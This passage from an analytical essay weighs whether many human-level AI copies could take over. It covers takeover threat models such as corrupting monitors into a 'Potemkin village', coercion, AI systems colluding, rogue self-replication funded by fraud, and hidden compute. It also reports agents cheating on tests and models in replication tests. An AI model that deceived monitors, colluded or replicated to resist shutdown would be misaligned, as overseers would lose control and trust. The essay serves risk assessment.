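A developer might spend all its money on training and have none left to run copies of the system. Karnofsky answers that once the system has proved valuable, someone will put up the same amount again, which seems likely.

If training runs kept growing fourfold a year, they would reach 10^30 FLOP around 2031, about five years before the date in Karnofsky's example. But the number of copies probably wouldn't grow as fast, because developers usually enlarge a model when they train it with more compute. If the model's size grew with the square root of training compute, a run 2,000 times larger would provide enough compute for only about 45 times as many copies, or 7 million. Lower running costs would raise that number. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, even without growth in investment.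 Hundreds of millions of copies are therefore conceivable in the 2030s, but the compute used for 2025's largest training runs could run far fewer.

### From numbers to ability

Having 160,000 workers of human ability is not the same as having one worker 160,000 times as able. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of a thousand judges is right 60% of the time. If they err independently, the majority is almost always right, but if they are identical and see the same evidence, the majority is right 60% of the time, the same as a single judge. Real copies fall in between, since they can start from different instructions and make different random choices.

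The chance that at least one of many systems seizes control depends on whether they fail independently. A commenter under *How dangerous is human-level AI?* imagines that a system trying to seize control must pass a thousand obstacles, each with a 1% chance of stopping it. A single system would have about a 0.004% chance of passing them all. If a thousand systems tried independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 4%. But if they were copies that all failed at the same obstacle, the chance would stay close to 0.004%.

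Identical minds may also be worse at finding new ideas. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) argues from research on organizations and the philosophy of science that we should expect deep breakthroughs to come from groups of agents that approach problems differently. Copies are also a poor check on one another, because of the same similarity that makes them loyal to one another. A developer could deliberately train a more varied group, but would then have less reason to expect its members to share a goal.

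Coordinating many systems also takes time and effort. The engineer Takuya Oikawa applies Brooks's law to AI agents in *マルチエージェントは「チーム」になれるのか* (及川, 2026), a Japanese column for software developers. Fred Brooks observed in 1975 that adding people to a late software project makes it later. One reason is that a team of 6 has 15 pairs of members who may need to talk, while a team of 12 has 66. For 160,000 copies the number of pairs is nearly 13 billion, so they would need a hierarchy, as any large organization does. Brooks's second reason, that newcomers take time to learn the project, hardly applies to AI systems. Genewein and colleagues point out that an operator can copy a system's memory along with its code, so a new copy can begin with everything the old one knew.

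Discussion can also divide larger groups. *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*, an article in the Croatian technology outlet Bug, describes a test by researchers linked to NTT Research and Harvard. Each agent saw part of a national flag and had to agree with the others on the country. Groups of sixteen did best. Smaller groups gathered too little evidence, while larger ones split into camps whose members confirmed one another's guesses. The test is a poor guide to how many hacking agents would work best together, but it shows that agents can split even when a question has a correct answer and they have no reason to disagree.

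Evidence from harder work suggests that extra agents mostly save time. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports results from Anthropic's documentation for its model Claude Opus 5.5. Going from one agent to 10 brought the biggest improvement. A hundred agents did far better than 10 or 30 when every group had two hours, but the smaller groups caught up when they had longer.

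Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, measures the loss with λ, a parameter economists use to describe how well a task divides among workers. The rate of work grows as the number of workers raised to the power λ, so at λ = 1 doubling the workers doubles the speed, while at λ = 0.5 doubling the speed takes four times as many workers. According to Understanding AI, Ord puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, close to economists' estimates for human teams. If that held for 160,000 copies on a single task, which is far beyond anything he measured, they would work only about 400 to 4,400 times as fast as one copy. The size of the population would also matter less, since a population 2,000 times smaller would work only about 45 to 200 times more slowly.

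The writer Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, is more pessimistic about problems that are hard rather than merely long. He thinks the clearest evidence from larger teams points to logarithmic returns or worse, meaning that each tenfold increase in agents adds at most the same small amount to the difficulty of the problems they can solve. At a logarithmic rate, going from a thousand agents to a billion would help only about twice as much as going from one to a thousand. Naam admits that the data are thin, and he is writing about whether agents can improve AI software, not take over. But if finding a winning strategy is that kind of problem, Karnofsky's millions of AI systems would help much less than one would expect from their number.

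OpenAI's best-known result with many agents fits this view. In September 2026, the company announced that about 10,000 agents had solved a famous mathematical problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Naam puts the length of the run at 88 hours. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent AI at OpenAI, said he wouldn't give the multi-agent approach even 10% of the credit, because the company had "trained a very powerful model". He thought 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI hadn't tested that because such runs are so expensive.

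Even so, Understanding AI argues that speed and ability may not be so different. If Ord's range applied to the Navier–Stokes run, one agent working alone would have needed one to six years. That delay might not matter for a theorem, but a plan that takes years may be worthless against people who can patch their software and change their passwords, while the same plan carried out in four days might work.

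There is also some evidence that groups of agents can do things no single agent can. Understanding AI describes experiments by scientists at Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, in which teams of agents beat individual agents on some tests, even when the individuals had plenty of time. On one task, only the team finished. Teams helped most on long tasks where the agents could check their progress.

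Whether numbers help therefore depends on the task. A large population is well suited to searching for security holes, because thousands of copies can look in different places, a failed search does little harm, and all the copies can immediately use a hole that one of them finds. Persuading many people one at a time is also easy to divide among copies. Secrecy, however, gets harder to keep as the population grows. If each copy independently had a one-in-a-million chance per year of giving the plan away, the chance of exposure within a year would be 15% for 160,000 copies, and exposure would be practically certain for 300 million. Planning the whole campaign may be hard to divide among copies at all, which was Bostrom's worry about strategic cognition. A large population of human-level systems would thus look superhuman at some parts of a takeover and ordinary at others, and success might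 depend on the ordinary parts.

### When a population counts as a superintelligence

The dispute is partly about the definition of "superintelligence". Karnofsky uses the word for individual systems with capabilities vastly beyond those of people, while Bostrom also includes a collective form whose members can have ordinary abilities. If the billions of AI copies Karnofsky describes could run an economy larger than the human one and defeat the rest of the world, the two would disagree only about whether to call those copies a superintelligence.

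Genewein and colleagues also allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances. Under their definition, it must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and do so perhaps ten times faster, in virtually every domain. They acknowledge that a system at expert level across a broad range of tasks would arguably be a kind of superintelligence too, somewhere between their two categories.

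Over the decade, 30,000 experts put in 300,000 working years. The 160,000 copies, working day and night, put in about 700,000 in a single year. If each copy is as good as one expert, and Ord's range for λ applies to both groups, the copies get about as much done in that year as the experts do in the decade, or up to 40% more. Whether a population of this size counts as a superintelligence can therefore depend on λ, a coordination parameter that nobody has measured at that scale. It can also depend on whether the copies match experts or only the median person, the level Genewein and colleagues use for human-level AI.

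Better definitions would settle only part of the disagreement. If a large group of human-level systems can count as a superintelligence, then someone could create one by buying chips to run more copies, without any system improving itself or any single copy becoming more capable. A safety test of one copy would show only the abilities of a competent worker. In Bostrom's intelligence explosion, the warning sign would be an individual system getting visibly better at designing AI, though it might try to hide this. Whether a population well short of either definition could take over with enough outside help is also a factual question. Calling every successful population a superintelligence would make superintelligence necessary for takeover by definition, without helping anyone judge how many copies would be dangerous.

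### Claims that superintelligence already exists

Some writers, including the economics writer Noah Smith, think AI is already superintelligent. In *Superintelligence is already here, today* (March 2026), Smith argued that its abilities are "jagged", meaning much better than people's at some tasks and worse at others. By 2021, computers far exceeded people in speed, memory and calculation. Language models added roughly human-level language, pattern recognition and conceptual analysis. Together, these abilities let AI read a whole scientific literature in minutes and be an expert in every subject at once, which no person can do.

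Smith doesn't think the gaps matter much. Humans control the planet even though chimpanzees have better working memory and his rabbit can tell sounds apart better than he can. His evidence from research was modest at the time. AI had helped settle about 100 of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, mostly by finding results already in the literature, and in at least two cases it had produced an original proof with little human input. The Navier–Stokes result makes the mathematical part of his case look stronger now.

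The claim fails by Bostrom's definition, though, because Smith himself thinks AI may never get much better than people at judgement and intuition, which taking control of a country would presumably require a lot of. The comparison with chimpanzees is also less helpful than it looks, because people are better than chimpanzees at planning and cooperation, and current AI is not obviously better than people at either.

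Smith bets that AI could take over the Earth today if it had permanent autonomy with long-term memory, highly capable robots and full automation of its own production. If he is right, present AI is intelligent enough for a takeover but lacks nearly everything else it would need. This implies that superintelligence, in his sense, isn't sufficient for a takeover.

*Settlement and Governance Behind the AI Frontier*, published by RAND in October 2026, makes a different version of the claim. It is one researcher's perspective, not a finding of the organization. The researcher argues that a "distributed superintelligence" already exists, because millions of models and agents spread and coordinate until together they can do things that no single model can. On this view, AI's power comes largely from combining ordinary intelligence with the properties of machines, such as speed, memory and the low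 cost of copying and running them. The researcher concludes that governments should look beyond a handful of leading companies to the open-weight models that anyone can download and run.

That conclusion may well be right even if the label isn't. A city or a postal system can do things that no single person in it can. But Bostrom's collective form of superintelligence must vastly outperform every existing system, which is a much higher bar. *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026) adds that groups have mechanisms of collective stupidity as well as collective intelligence. Connecting millions of agents could just as easily spread their mistakes.

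The larger gap is between systems being connected and systems acting together. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) asks when it makes sense to treat a group of agents as a single agent, and warns that simple systems might inadvertently form one with goals that none of its members has. It also notes that competing agents may rapidly exhaust a shared resource, which is nearly the opposite of pursuing a common plan. Millions of agents now answer customers, write software and trade shares for owners who want different things. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents worked together to cheat on tests in 2026. This is a better example of many systems acting as one, but the agents all belonged to a single company and ran on its infrastructure.

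## Whether such systems could defeat organised resistance

OpenAI owned the computers that its 1,200 cheating agents ran on, so it could stop them by switching the computers off. A takeover requires AI systems that people can't or won't switch off. Some argue that only a superintelligence could avoid being shut down, because humans have the servers, nearly all the weapons and AI systems of their own.

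### Why human-level systems might lose

The cybersecurity entrepreneur Zack Korman is confident that people would win. In Liron Shapira's interview *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, he says they could "trivially defeat a country of Einsteins in a data center". He expects AI to do visible damage long before it does anything irreversible, giving people chances to learn and fight back. If a company lost control of its systems, he argues, somebody elsewhere would notice, and the US president could order a drone strike on the data centre. Shapira replies that the opponent could be larger, with a billion minds running at ten times human speed. He also doubts that anyone has a "big red button" for all the AI companies at once.

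Korman is surely right about systems housed in one known building, since a government that wanted to destroy them could do so. His answer is weaker for systems spread across many countries and running on computers that people depend on.

Large numbers alone wouldn't give AI systems weapons. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply to Karnofsky, points out that commercially valuable research may be less immediately useful in a conflict than fleets of attack drones. It also argues that probably no one would know how to manage hundreds of millions of new workers arriving within about a year. It still describes Karnofsky's conclusion as plausible, on the grounds that a takeover probably doesn't depend on such large numbers.

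According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), RAND researchers concluded that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because of the safeguards in command-and-control systems. They thought this could change if armed forces built AI models into the chain of decisions, or if models gained unauthorized access to it. Only unauthorized access would require much skill from the AI.

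Biological weapons don't require an army, but somebody has to make them. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, compares the task to building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the model. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replies that an AI could trick a person into doing the work. He can easily imagine this of an AI like those already deployed "if it was much smarter and more strategic". That is a major condition, so his reply doesn't answer Xing's objection for present systems.

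A system that expects to lose also has a reason not to start. Suppose it values success at *S*, failure at *F* and carrying on as it is at *C*. If its chance of success is *p*, an attempt is worth making only when

*p* > (*C* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*)

If a successful takeover is worth 100 to a system, a failed one 0 and continuing to work 40, an attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 40%. A human-level system facing armies and police would rarely have that chance, so it would usually do better to keep working.

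But the threshold is lower for a system that places less value on carrying on as it is. A system that expects its developer to retrain or replace it next month may value carrying on at only 2, and would then attempt a takeover with a 3% chance of success. Systems can also misjudge their chances. Overconfident systems attack early and fail, which warns people, while systems that judge well wait. A long period without attempts may therefore mean either that the systems do not aim to take over or that they expect to fail.

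### Yudkowsky and Soares on losing to something smarter

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks we can expect people to lose a conflict with a smarter AI without knowing how they would lose. In *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he says he can't predict how such a conflict would go, just as he can't predict how you would lose at chess to Stockfish, one of the strongest programs. If he could foresee Stockfish's moves, he could play that well himself.

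Critics such as Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, find this argument unsatisfying. She told Scripps News that a scientific claim has to be falsifiable, or it starts to look like a religious one. The chess analogy makes a testable prediction about chess, since anyone can play the chess engine Stockfish and lose, but nobody can run the corresponding test for a takeover.

A more serious problem with the analogy is that chess players begin with equal pieces. Stockfish would lose to a good amateur if it had to start with a king and a few pawns. In a conflict with AI, people would begin with nearly all the pieces, and the AI would need a large enough advantage in skill to make up for that. Yudkowsky's answer relies on the machine being much smarter, and the analogy gives little reason to expect a human-level system to win from such a position.

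Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the full case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence would win because it would understand things like biology and the human mind better than people do, and could use that understanding in ways nobody had thought to guard against. In their account, it could begin with an internet connection, money and human helpers, and would later build its own infrastructure so that it no longer needed people.

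The book also tells a story about a system called Sable, which is not yet superintelligent when it first acts. Sable is already better than people at some kinds of thinking, but it avoids building a smarter successor because it can't be sure the successor would share its aims. It escapes its developer's control, acquires money and computers, and recruits people who mostly don't know what they are working for. It becomes superintelligent only after an engineered disease has weakened humanity and made people more dependent on AI.

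In the story, a weaker system gets through the stage at which people could most easily have stopped it by staying hidden and acquiring resources. This is close to Karnofsky's claim, and it is notable because the two writers put so much weight on superintelligence. But a story is poor evidence about likelihood because its writers decide which steps succeed, including whether a suspicious engineer looks in the right place early on and Sable loses.

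### Coercion, alliances and bargaining

Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term risks of AI, thinks one can say more than Yudkowsky does about how a takeover might happen. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the chess argument to him in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Shulman replied that people who can't predict a grandmaster's moves still know that great players build up a better position and convert it into captures. He argues that if a takeover is likely, it shouldn't be very hard to sketch some rough ways it could happen.

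In Shulman's account, a takeover would begin with cyberattacks. Developers use software to train, monitor and restrict AI systems. Systems that took over the computers running that software could change those controls while their owners kept receiving favourable reports. He compares the result to a Potemkin village. Companies and armies would keep expanding their AI because it seemed to be working well. The systems could then take openly hostile steps without any risk that training would correct them, and the loss of physical control would come later.

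Shulman's account is the best reply to Korman, who expects people to fight back once they see the damage. People could lose the means of stopping the systems before they knew they needed to. But the systems would have to deceive everyone who checks on them for as long as the preparations last, including people who don't rely on the compromised computers. A rival firm's security team or an electricity company's meter readings might still expose them.

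Once the systems were acting openly, they could coerce people. Patel summarizes Shulman's examples as threatening mutually assured destruction with biological weapons, seizing infrastructure by cyberattack, building robot armies and spreading "seed" AIs that nobody could fully eradicate. Such threats could make up for having a small army. North Korea, for example, is much weaker than the United States, but it can inflict heavy losses on an attacker.

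The strategist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence, which uses threats to discourage an opponent from acting, from compellence, which uses them to make an opponent act. Deterrence is usually easier, and nuclear states have been much better at preventing invasions than at dictating policy to their neighbours. A machine with a credible threat might therefore prevent people from switching it off, and so protect whatever it had already gained, but be unable to govern them.

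The systems could also bargain. Shulman imagines them offering technology and other advantages to countries that collaborate, and negotiating with factions within countries. He suggests assuming that they would be at least as good at this as effective human politicians, a standard that a human-level system might meet. But effective politicians also rely on offices, parties and laws, and most people with the same talents never gain political power.

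The labour of 160,000 skilled copies would be worth a lot to a small, isolated state, but the state would have less reason to make a dangerous bargain with outlaw systems if it could rent similar ones from a company. The best customers would be governments and factions that couldn't buy AI legally or that expected to lose a war without help.

Shulman is also writing about future systems. He expects the risk of takeover to become serious at about the time when AI can do much, and then all, of the work of AI research. The routes to takeover he describes don't each require superintelligence, but he expects them to become available when systems are improving quickly.

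### The evidence from conquest

Small forces have sometimes defeated large states. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the AI Futures Project, described three cases in a 2020 essay, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell in 1521. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque took Goa and Malacca for Portugal in 1510 and 1511 with small fleets, thousands of miles from home. Kokotajlo argues that modest advantages in technology and cunning can be enough to take over, even against much larger forces.

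The Spanish conquest of the Aztecs is evidence that a side can win without a general advantage in intelligence. The Spaniards were not more intelligent than the Aztecs, so if intelligence decided conflicts, as the usual comparison between people and chimpanzees suggests, Cortés should have lost to a state of several million people.

But disease helped the conquerors in two of the three cases. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed many people there, including the emperor Cuitláhuac, before the final siege. An epidemic probably also killed Atahualpa's father, whose death led to the civil war that Pizarro found when he arrived. Albuquerque had no such help, because the peoples around the Indian Ocean had long been exposed to the same diseases as Europeans. He also conquered much less, holding ports and sea routes while the large inland states survived.

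Divisions among the defenders mattered at least as much. Tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs fought on Cortés's side in the siege, so the conquest was closer to a rebellion by the empire's neighbours and subjects, with Spanish weapons and leadership, than to a victory by 500 men. This makes the military achievement less surprising but the analogy with AI more worrying. The Tlaxcalans had sensible reasons for the alliance, but it ended with Spain ruling the whole region. Human factions could make the same mistake with machines, each hoping to use them against a rival.

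The three cases are also all successes, so they make a small expedition's chance of conquering a large state look much higher than it was. Other expeditions failed. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men, four of whom eventually reached Mexico. Hernando de Soto led over 600 men through what is now the southeastern United States from 1539, lost about half of them and founded no settlement. Albuquerque himself failed to take Aden in 1513.

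Survivorship bias in the record of conquests offers limited comfort, however, because those who fail can try again. Pizarro reached the Inca heartland on his third expedition. If each takeover attempt has a 2% chance of success and failures don't make people more careful, 50 attempts have a 64% chance of at least one success. Korman says history is full of things that could have gone badly for humanity and never did. This reassurance has a similar bias, because nobody would be left to report the worst outcomes, and things did go badly for some societies, such as the Aztecs, whose state was destroyed.

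Human-level AI would be weaker than the conquistadors in two ways. The Spaniards had steel, horses and guns that their opponents lacked, while a system trained on human writing learns mostly what people already know. The Spaniards also didn't depend on their opponents to keep functioning, whereas machines running on somebody else's computers could be shut down by the owners. But machines wouldn't have to cross an ocean, and the people they were trying to overcome would already rely on them for work. The conquests show that a small force doesn't need superintelligence to defeat a large state, but they are much weaker evidence that a force with no secret technology and no territory could do it.

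### Whether other AI systems would keep a balance of power

If many companies and governments have AI, other systems of similar ability would defend people against an attack by one group of systems, and the defenders would have the law, the armed forces and most of the world's hardware on their side. Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* raises this as a possible "balance of power" that would stop any one actor from bringing down civilization, but argues that the balance fails if the AI systems side with one another against people.

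Many safety schemes rely on one AI to police others. Shulman describes how such schemes could fail if all the AIs are interested in a takeover and see an opportunity to coordinate. They can then act at the same moment, so that none interrupts another. Having many separate systems offers no protection in that case, because the AIs meant to prevent a takeover are taking part in it.

The defenders' AI systems would join a takeover only if they had gone wrong too, and in a compatible way. That is plausible if companies train their systems by similar methods that share a flaw. It is less plausible if one careless company produces a hostile system while others produce loyal ones. The systems would also have to recognize each other as potential allies, communicate without their owners noticing, and trust each other enough to join before success is certain.

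People can exploit the last requirement by rewarding systems that report plots. Suppose a company's security system is invited to join a plot that has a 30% chance of success. It values success at 100 and failure at 0, so joining is worth 30. If its owners offer a reward worth 40 for reporting the plot, it should report. But if it thinks there is only a 50% chance that they will keep their promise, the offer is worth 20 and it should join. Human promises to AI systems are hard to enforce, but so are promises among conspirators, and a system that helps others take over can't be sure they will share what they gain. The plot also stays secret only if every system that could report it fails to notice it or keeps quiet.

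Attackers have an advantage in some fields. Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?* notes that in biology a defender may have to protect against a wide range of attacks, while an attacker needs only one that works. People could then be badly exposed even if the defending AI systems matched the attacking ones in number and capability. The balance is less clear in computer security, since defenders can inspect their own code and fix a hole before anyone uses it.

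A balance among AI systems could also last without helping people much. Spain and Portugal were rivals, yet in 1494 they agreed to divide the newly discovered lands outside Europe between themselves. Local rulers could sometimes play one European power against another, but the rivalry didn't keep them independent. AI systems with different aims might likewise compete and still agree that people shouldn't be able to switch any of them off. That would be a takeover by Christiano's definition. Human control depends on some capable systems staying loyal to people, and conflicting goals among AI systems don't guarantee that.

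### Christiano's forecast of November 2026

In the second of his three Hinton Lectures, held in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026, Christiano argued that AI might soon be able to overpower human institutions if it tried. He sees advantages for AI in hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he said current systems are already adept at complex cyberattacks on businesses and governments, and that more powerful ones could also run manipulation campaigns, invent weapons, and commandeer robots and infrastructure.

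The systems he has in mind are far stronger than today's. He said that if progress continues as it has since 2018, four years from now the world could have billions of systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think much faster. He sees no evidence that progress will slow in that time. He also thinks AI could speed up its own development as it has sped up mathematics, which he believes advanced more in October 2026 than in the previous decade. Machine learning research is messier than mathematics and needs more compute, but companies are investing far more in automating it.

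Christiano thinks shutdown would be hard mostly because of how people would act. Anyone who stops using AI takes a risk while rival companies and countries continue. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as worrying that if a company built very powerful AI and then delayed its release, the system might leak or be stolen, and a less careful competitor would then have it too. Christiano also doubts that current methods of assessing risk would reveal the danger in time.

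These are good reasons to expect that people will be slow to give up profitable AI, but they are less persuasive about an attack in progress. A government may hesitate much less when machines are attacking it, as Korman expects. Christiano's case is strongest if the machines get too far ahead before anyone decides to act.

His probabilities are for several different events. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) gives his estimates from September and the second lecture, and Mowshowitz gives those from the podcast.

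| When | What Christiano was estimating | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Catastrophic loss of control within one year | 4% | Infobae |
| September | Catastrophic loss of control within three years | 15% | Infobae |
| First lecture | Takeover, if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can | "something like a coin flip" | Christiano |
| Second lecture | Sustained acceleration of AI progress | About two thirds, up from 50% two months earlier | Infobae |
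| November podcast | Superintelligence within one year, if development doesn't slow | About one third | Mowshowitz |
| November podcast | Loss of control within one year | Nearer 10% than 1% | Mowshowitz |

Christiano says he has no quantitative model and that any such number is a subjective opinion, so small differences between the estimates mean little. The podcast figures still help to show what worries him. If the risk of losing control within a year is 10%, and all of it comes from a one-third chance of superintelligence, he would be giving people about a 70% chance of keeping control for the rest of that year if superintelligence arrived. If weaker systems account for some of the risk, that chance is higher.

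Christiano's forecast doesn't show that present systems could take over. He told Patel there was a reasonable chance that within a year developers would produce systems "much better than humans at almost everything", with which people could hardly compete. That is very close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, published before the lectures, he also spoke of systems that people might face in six to 18 months, and of how hard it would be to prevail if those systems wanted to fight. Someone could accept all his numbers and still believe that human-level systems would lose.

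Part of Christiano's case suggests that the first steps might need less. He argues that if a much stronger model repeated the Hugging Face attack, which he reads as an early version of the same pattern, the developer might be unable to afford to undo it. The system could then seize more to protect what it had. Mowshowitz thinks many people would doubt that such an incident could escalate. He lists several ways it might end well, including that the system stops once it gets its reward, or that people notice while they can still reverse the damage. Whether they could reverse it would depend partly on whether the system still needed the developer's computers.

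## Whether machines can obtain and keep their own compute

To survive attempts to switch them off, human-level systems would eventually need compute that nobody could take back. Vast amounts of compute exist, and agents already run on a good deal of it with the owners' permission, but neither fact shows that agents could keep it if the owners wanted it back.

### Access and possession

Anthropic gives its agents access to a lot of compute. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) reports that in August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. That is about a fifth of the 160,000 copies that could run for a year on the compute used to train Grok 4.

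Every action these agents take passes through an online monitor before it takes effect. In August the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A separate system looks at the agents' activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those reach a person.

Anthropic can stop any of these agents, so they have access to compute but don't possess it. But people see only one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts, so the company's control depends heavily on its monitoring software. The figures also come from Anthropic itself, although Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees'. If agents corrupted the monitor, as in Shulman's account of a takeover, they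 could use the chips for their own purposes. They still wouldn't possess the chips, because anyone who found out could turn the machines off.

Most of the ways an agent might get compute would give it only partial or temporary control. It could use a hacked server until the owner noticed, or a server rented under a false name until the provider cancelled the account. If a human accomplice bought the chips, no other owner could reclaim them, but the accomplice could unplug them and the police could seize them. To keep compute against determined opponents, an agent would have to hide it, defend it, or spread across so many machines that losing any one of them hardly mattered.

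### Who holds the chips

Nvidia designs most of the chips that leading AI systems run on, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta are among the largest owners of AI chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of what they use. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips in 2024, about twice as many as Meta.

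This concentration makes most of the world's AI compute fairly easy to find and switch off, since it sits in large buildings whose owners, addresses and electricity bills are known. The concentration also means that agents that gained control of a single company's systems would have far more compute than they could collect elsewhere. They would then be in the position Korman describes, running in a building that a government could bomb.

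Whether agents could do without such buildings depends on the size of the model. The chips have to hold all of its parameters in fast memory while it runs. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model that anyone can download, has 122 billion parameters and takes up about 119 gigabytes. An H100, one of Nvidia's Hopper chips, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs two. With the same amount of memory per parameter, a trillion-parameter model would need 13 H100s, or in practice 16, because they usually come in servers of eight.

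Those chips also need fast links. A model produces text one token at a time, and each token has to pass through all the model's layers before the next can start. Unless all the layers fit on one chip, results have to move between chips for every token. The delay is tiny inside a data centre. But if the 13 chips were in 13 homes around the world, with a delay of a twentieth of a second at each handover, one token would take about 0.65 seconds. An agent would then produce roughly 1.5 tokens a second, compared with the 50 assumed in the earlier estimates. The network could make up some of the loss by working on many tasks at once, but each agent would still be very slow.

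Large models are therefore hard to hide, much more so than small ones. This is a problem for the claim that machines could hold their own compute, because the systems most able to plan a takeover would also be the most dependent on a few well-known data centres.

### What a million dollars rents

The most obvious way to get compute without breaking into anything is to pay for it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, Palisade Research, May 2026) gives a price of $5–8 an hour for a pair of H100s from cloud providers. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the bottom of that range, $1 million rents 400,000 chip-hours, enough to run about 46 chips for a year. At $4, the top, it rents enough to run about 29.

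The table compares this with the chips needed to run one installed copy of a model. The prices and the hardware for the two Qwen models come from Air and colleagues. The trillion-parameter model is the example above.

| Model | Chips for one installation | Installations that $1 million runs for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | One A100, an older Nvidia chip, at $1–2 an hour | 57–114 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Two H100s at $5–8 an hour for the pair | 14–23 |
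| A model with a trillion parameters | 16 H100s at $2.50–4 an hour each | 1.8–2.9 |

One installation can do the work of many agents, because its chips can process many tasks together. The number of agents depends on the model. With the earlier example of a model with 100 billion active parameters, each agent needs 10^13 FLOP per second. An H100 can in theory do about 10^15. If it achieves a tenth of that, each chip supports ten agents, and the 46 chips would support about 460. Running as many agents as Anthropic does would take 3,000 chips and cost about $66 million a year.

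On these assumptions, an agent costs only 25 cents an hour to run. A system that could do a skilled person's remote work should be able to earn that, even if it operated illegally and had to take badly paid jobs. Competition from legal agents would lower its earnings, but not obviously below the cost of the chips. So for a human-level system, the price of compute is probably a smaller obstacle than opening an account, getting paid and avoiding detection.

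### METR's rogue replication model

METR, a research organization that tests what AI systems can do, examined those obstacles in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). In its scenario, a capable model first gets out of its developer's control, for instance because somebody steals or publishes its weights (its parameters). Copies of the model then earn or steal money, spend it on compute and run more copies, which do the same. Together, the copies might eventually do the work of thousands or even millions of people. They might also spread across hidden clusters of chips and so survive attempts to shut them down.

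METR's example of how agents could make money was business email compromise, a fraud in which someone poses as a manager or supplier and asks for a payment. It estimated that agents with 5% of this market would take hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Agents can't sign contracts as legal persons, but METR thought they could probably buy chips through front companies. They could also buy gaming cards in ordinary shops. METR estimated that these cards made up about 10% of the compute then available for running models. It concluded that there was no decisive barrier to large-scale replication.

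At $2.50 per chip-hour, revenue of $200 million a year would rent about 9,100 chips, enough for about 91,000 agents if each chip ran ten. A million agents would cost about $2.2 billion a year, unless the models became much cheaper to run. The lower end of METR's range of thousands to millions of agents therefore looks reasonable, but the upper end looks hard to reach.

The 5% share is the weakest part of the estimate, because it is an assumption about how well agents would do against banks, police and rival criminals, many of whom would have AI too. Fraud on that scale would also make companies check their payments more carefully. Finding no decisive barrier does not rule out a long series of ordinary ones, any of which might stop most attempts. METR was also describing future systems, since the models available in 2024 could hardly manage the individual steps.

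### What agents have managed in tests

Models have since got much better at the steps needed for self-replication. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives results for 11 tasks that cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining compute, copying the model onto that compute and staying there. The tasks include buying compute from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

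The institute nevertheless thought that such systems were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The tasks are simplified, and a real agent would have to complete several in a row without anyone noticing. An agent with a 60% chance at each of four independent stages would get through all four only 13% of the time. The models were also better at getting money and compute than at installing themselves and staying in place, the steps closest to possessing compute. The institute saw no model try to replicate without being told to.

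Air and colleagues tested the installation step in a single run from start to finish. They told an agent to break into a server and set up a working copy of a model there, along with the software that lets the model act as an agent. The results below exclude runs in which the model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused in more than half of its runs.

| Model | Released | Runs that produced a working copy |
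|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

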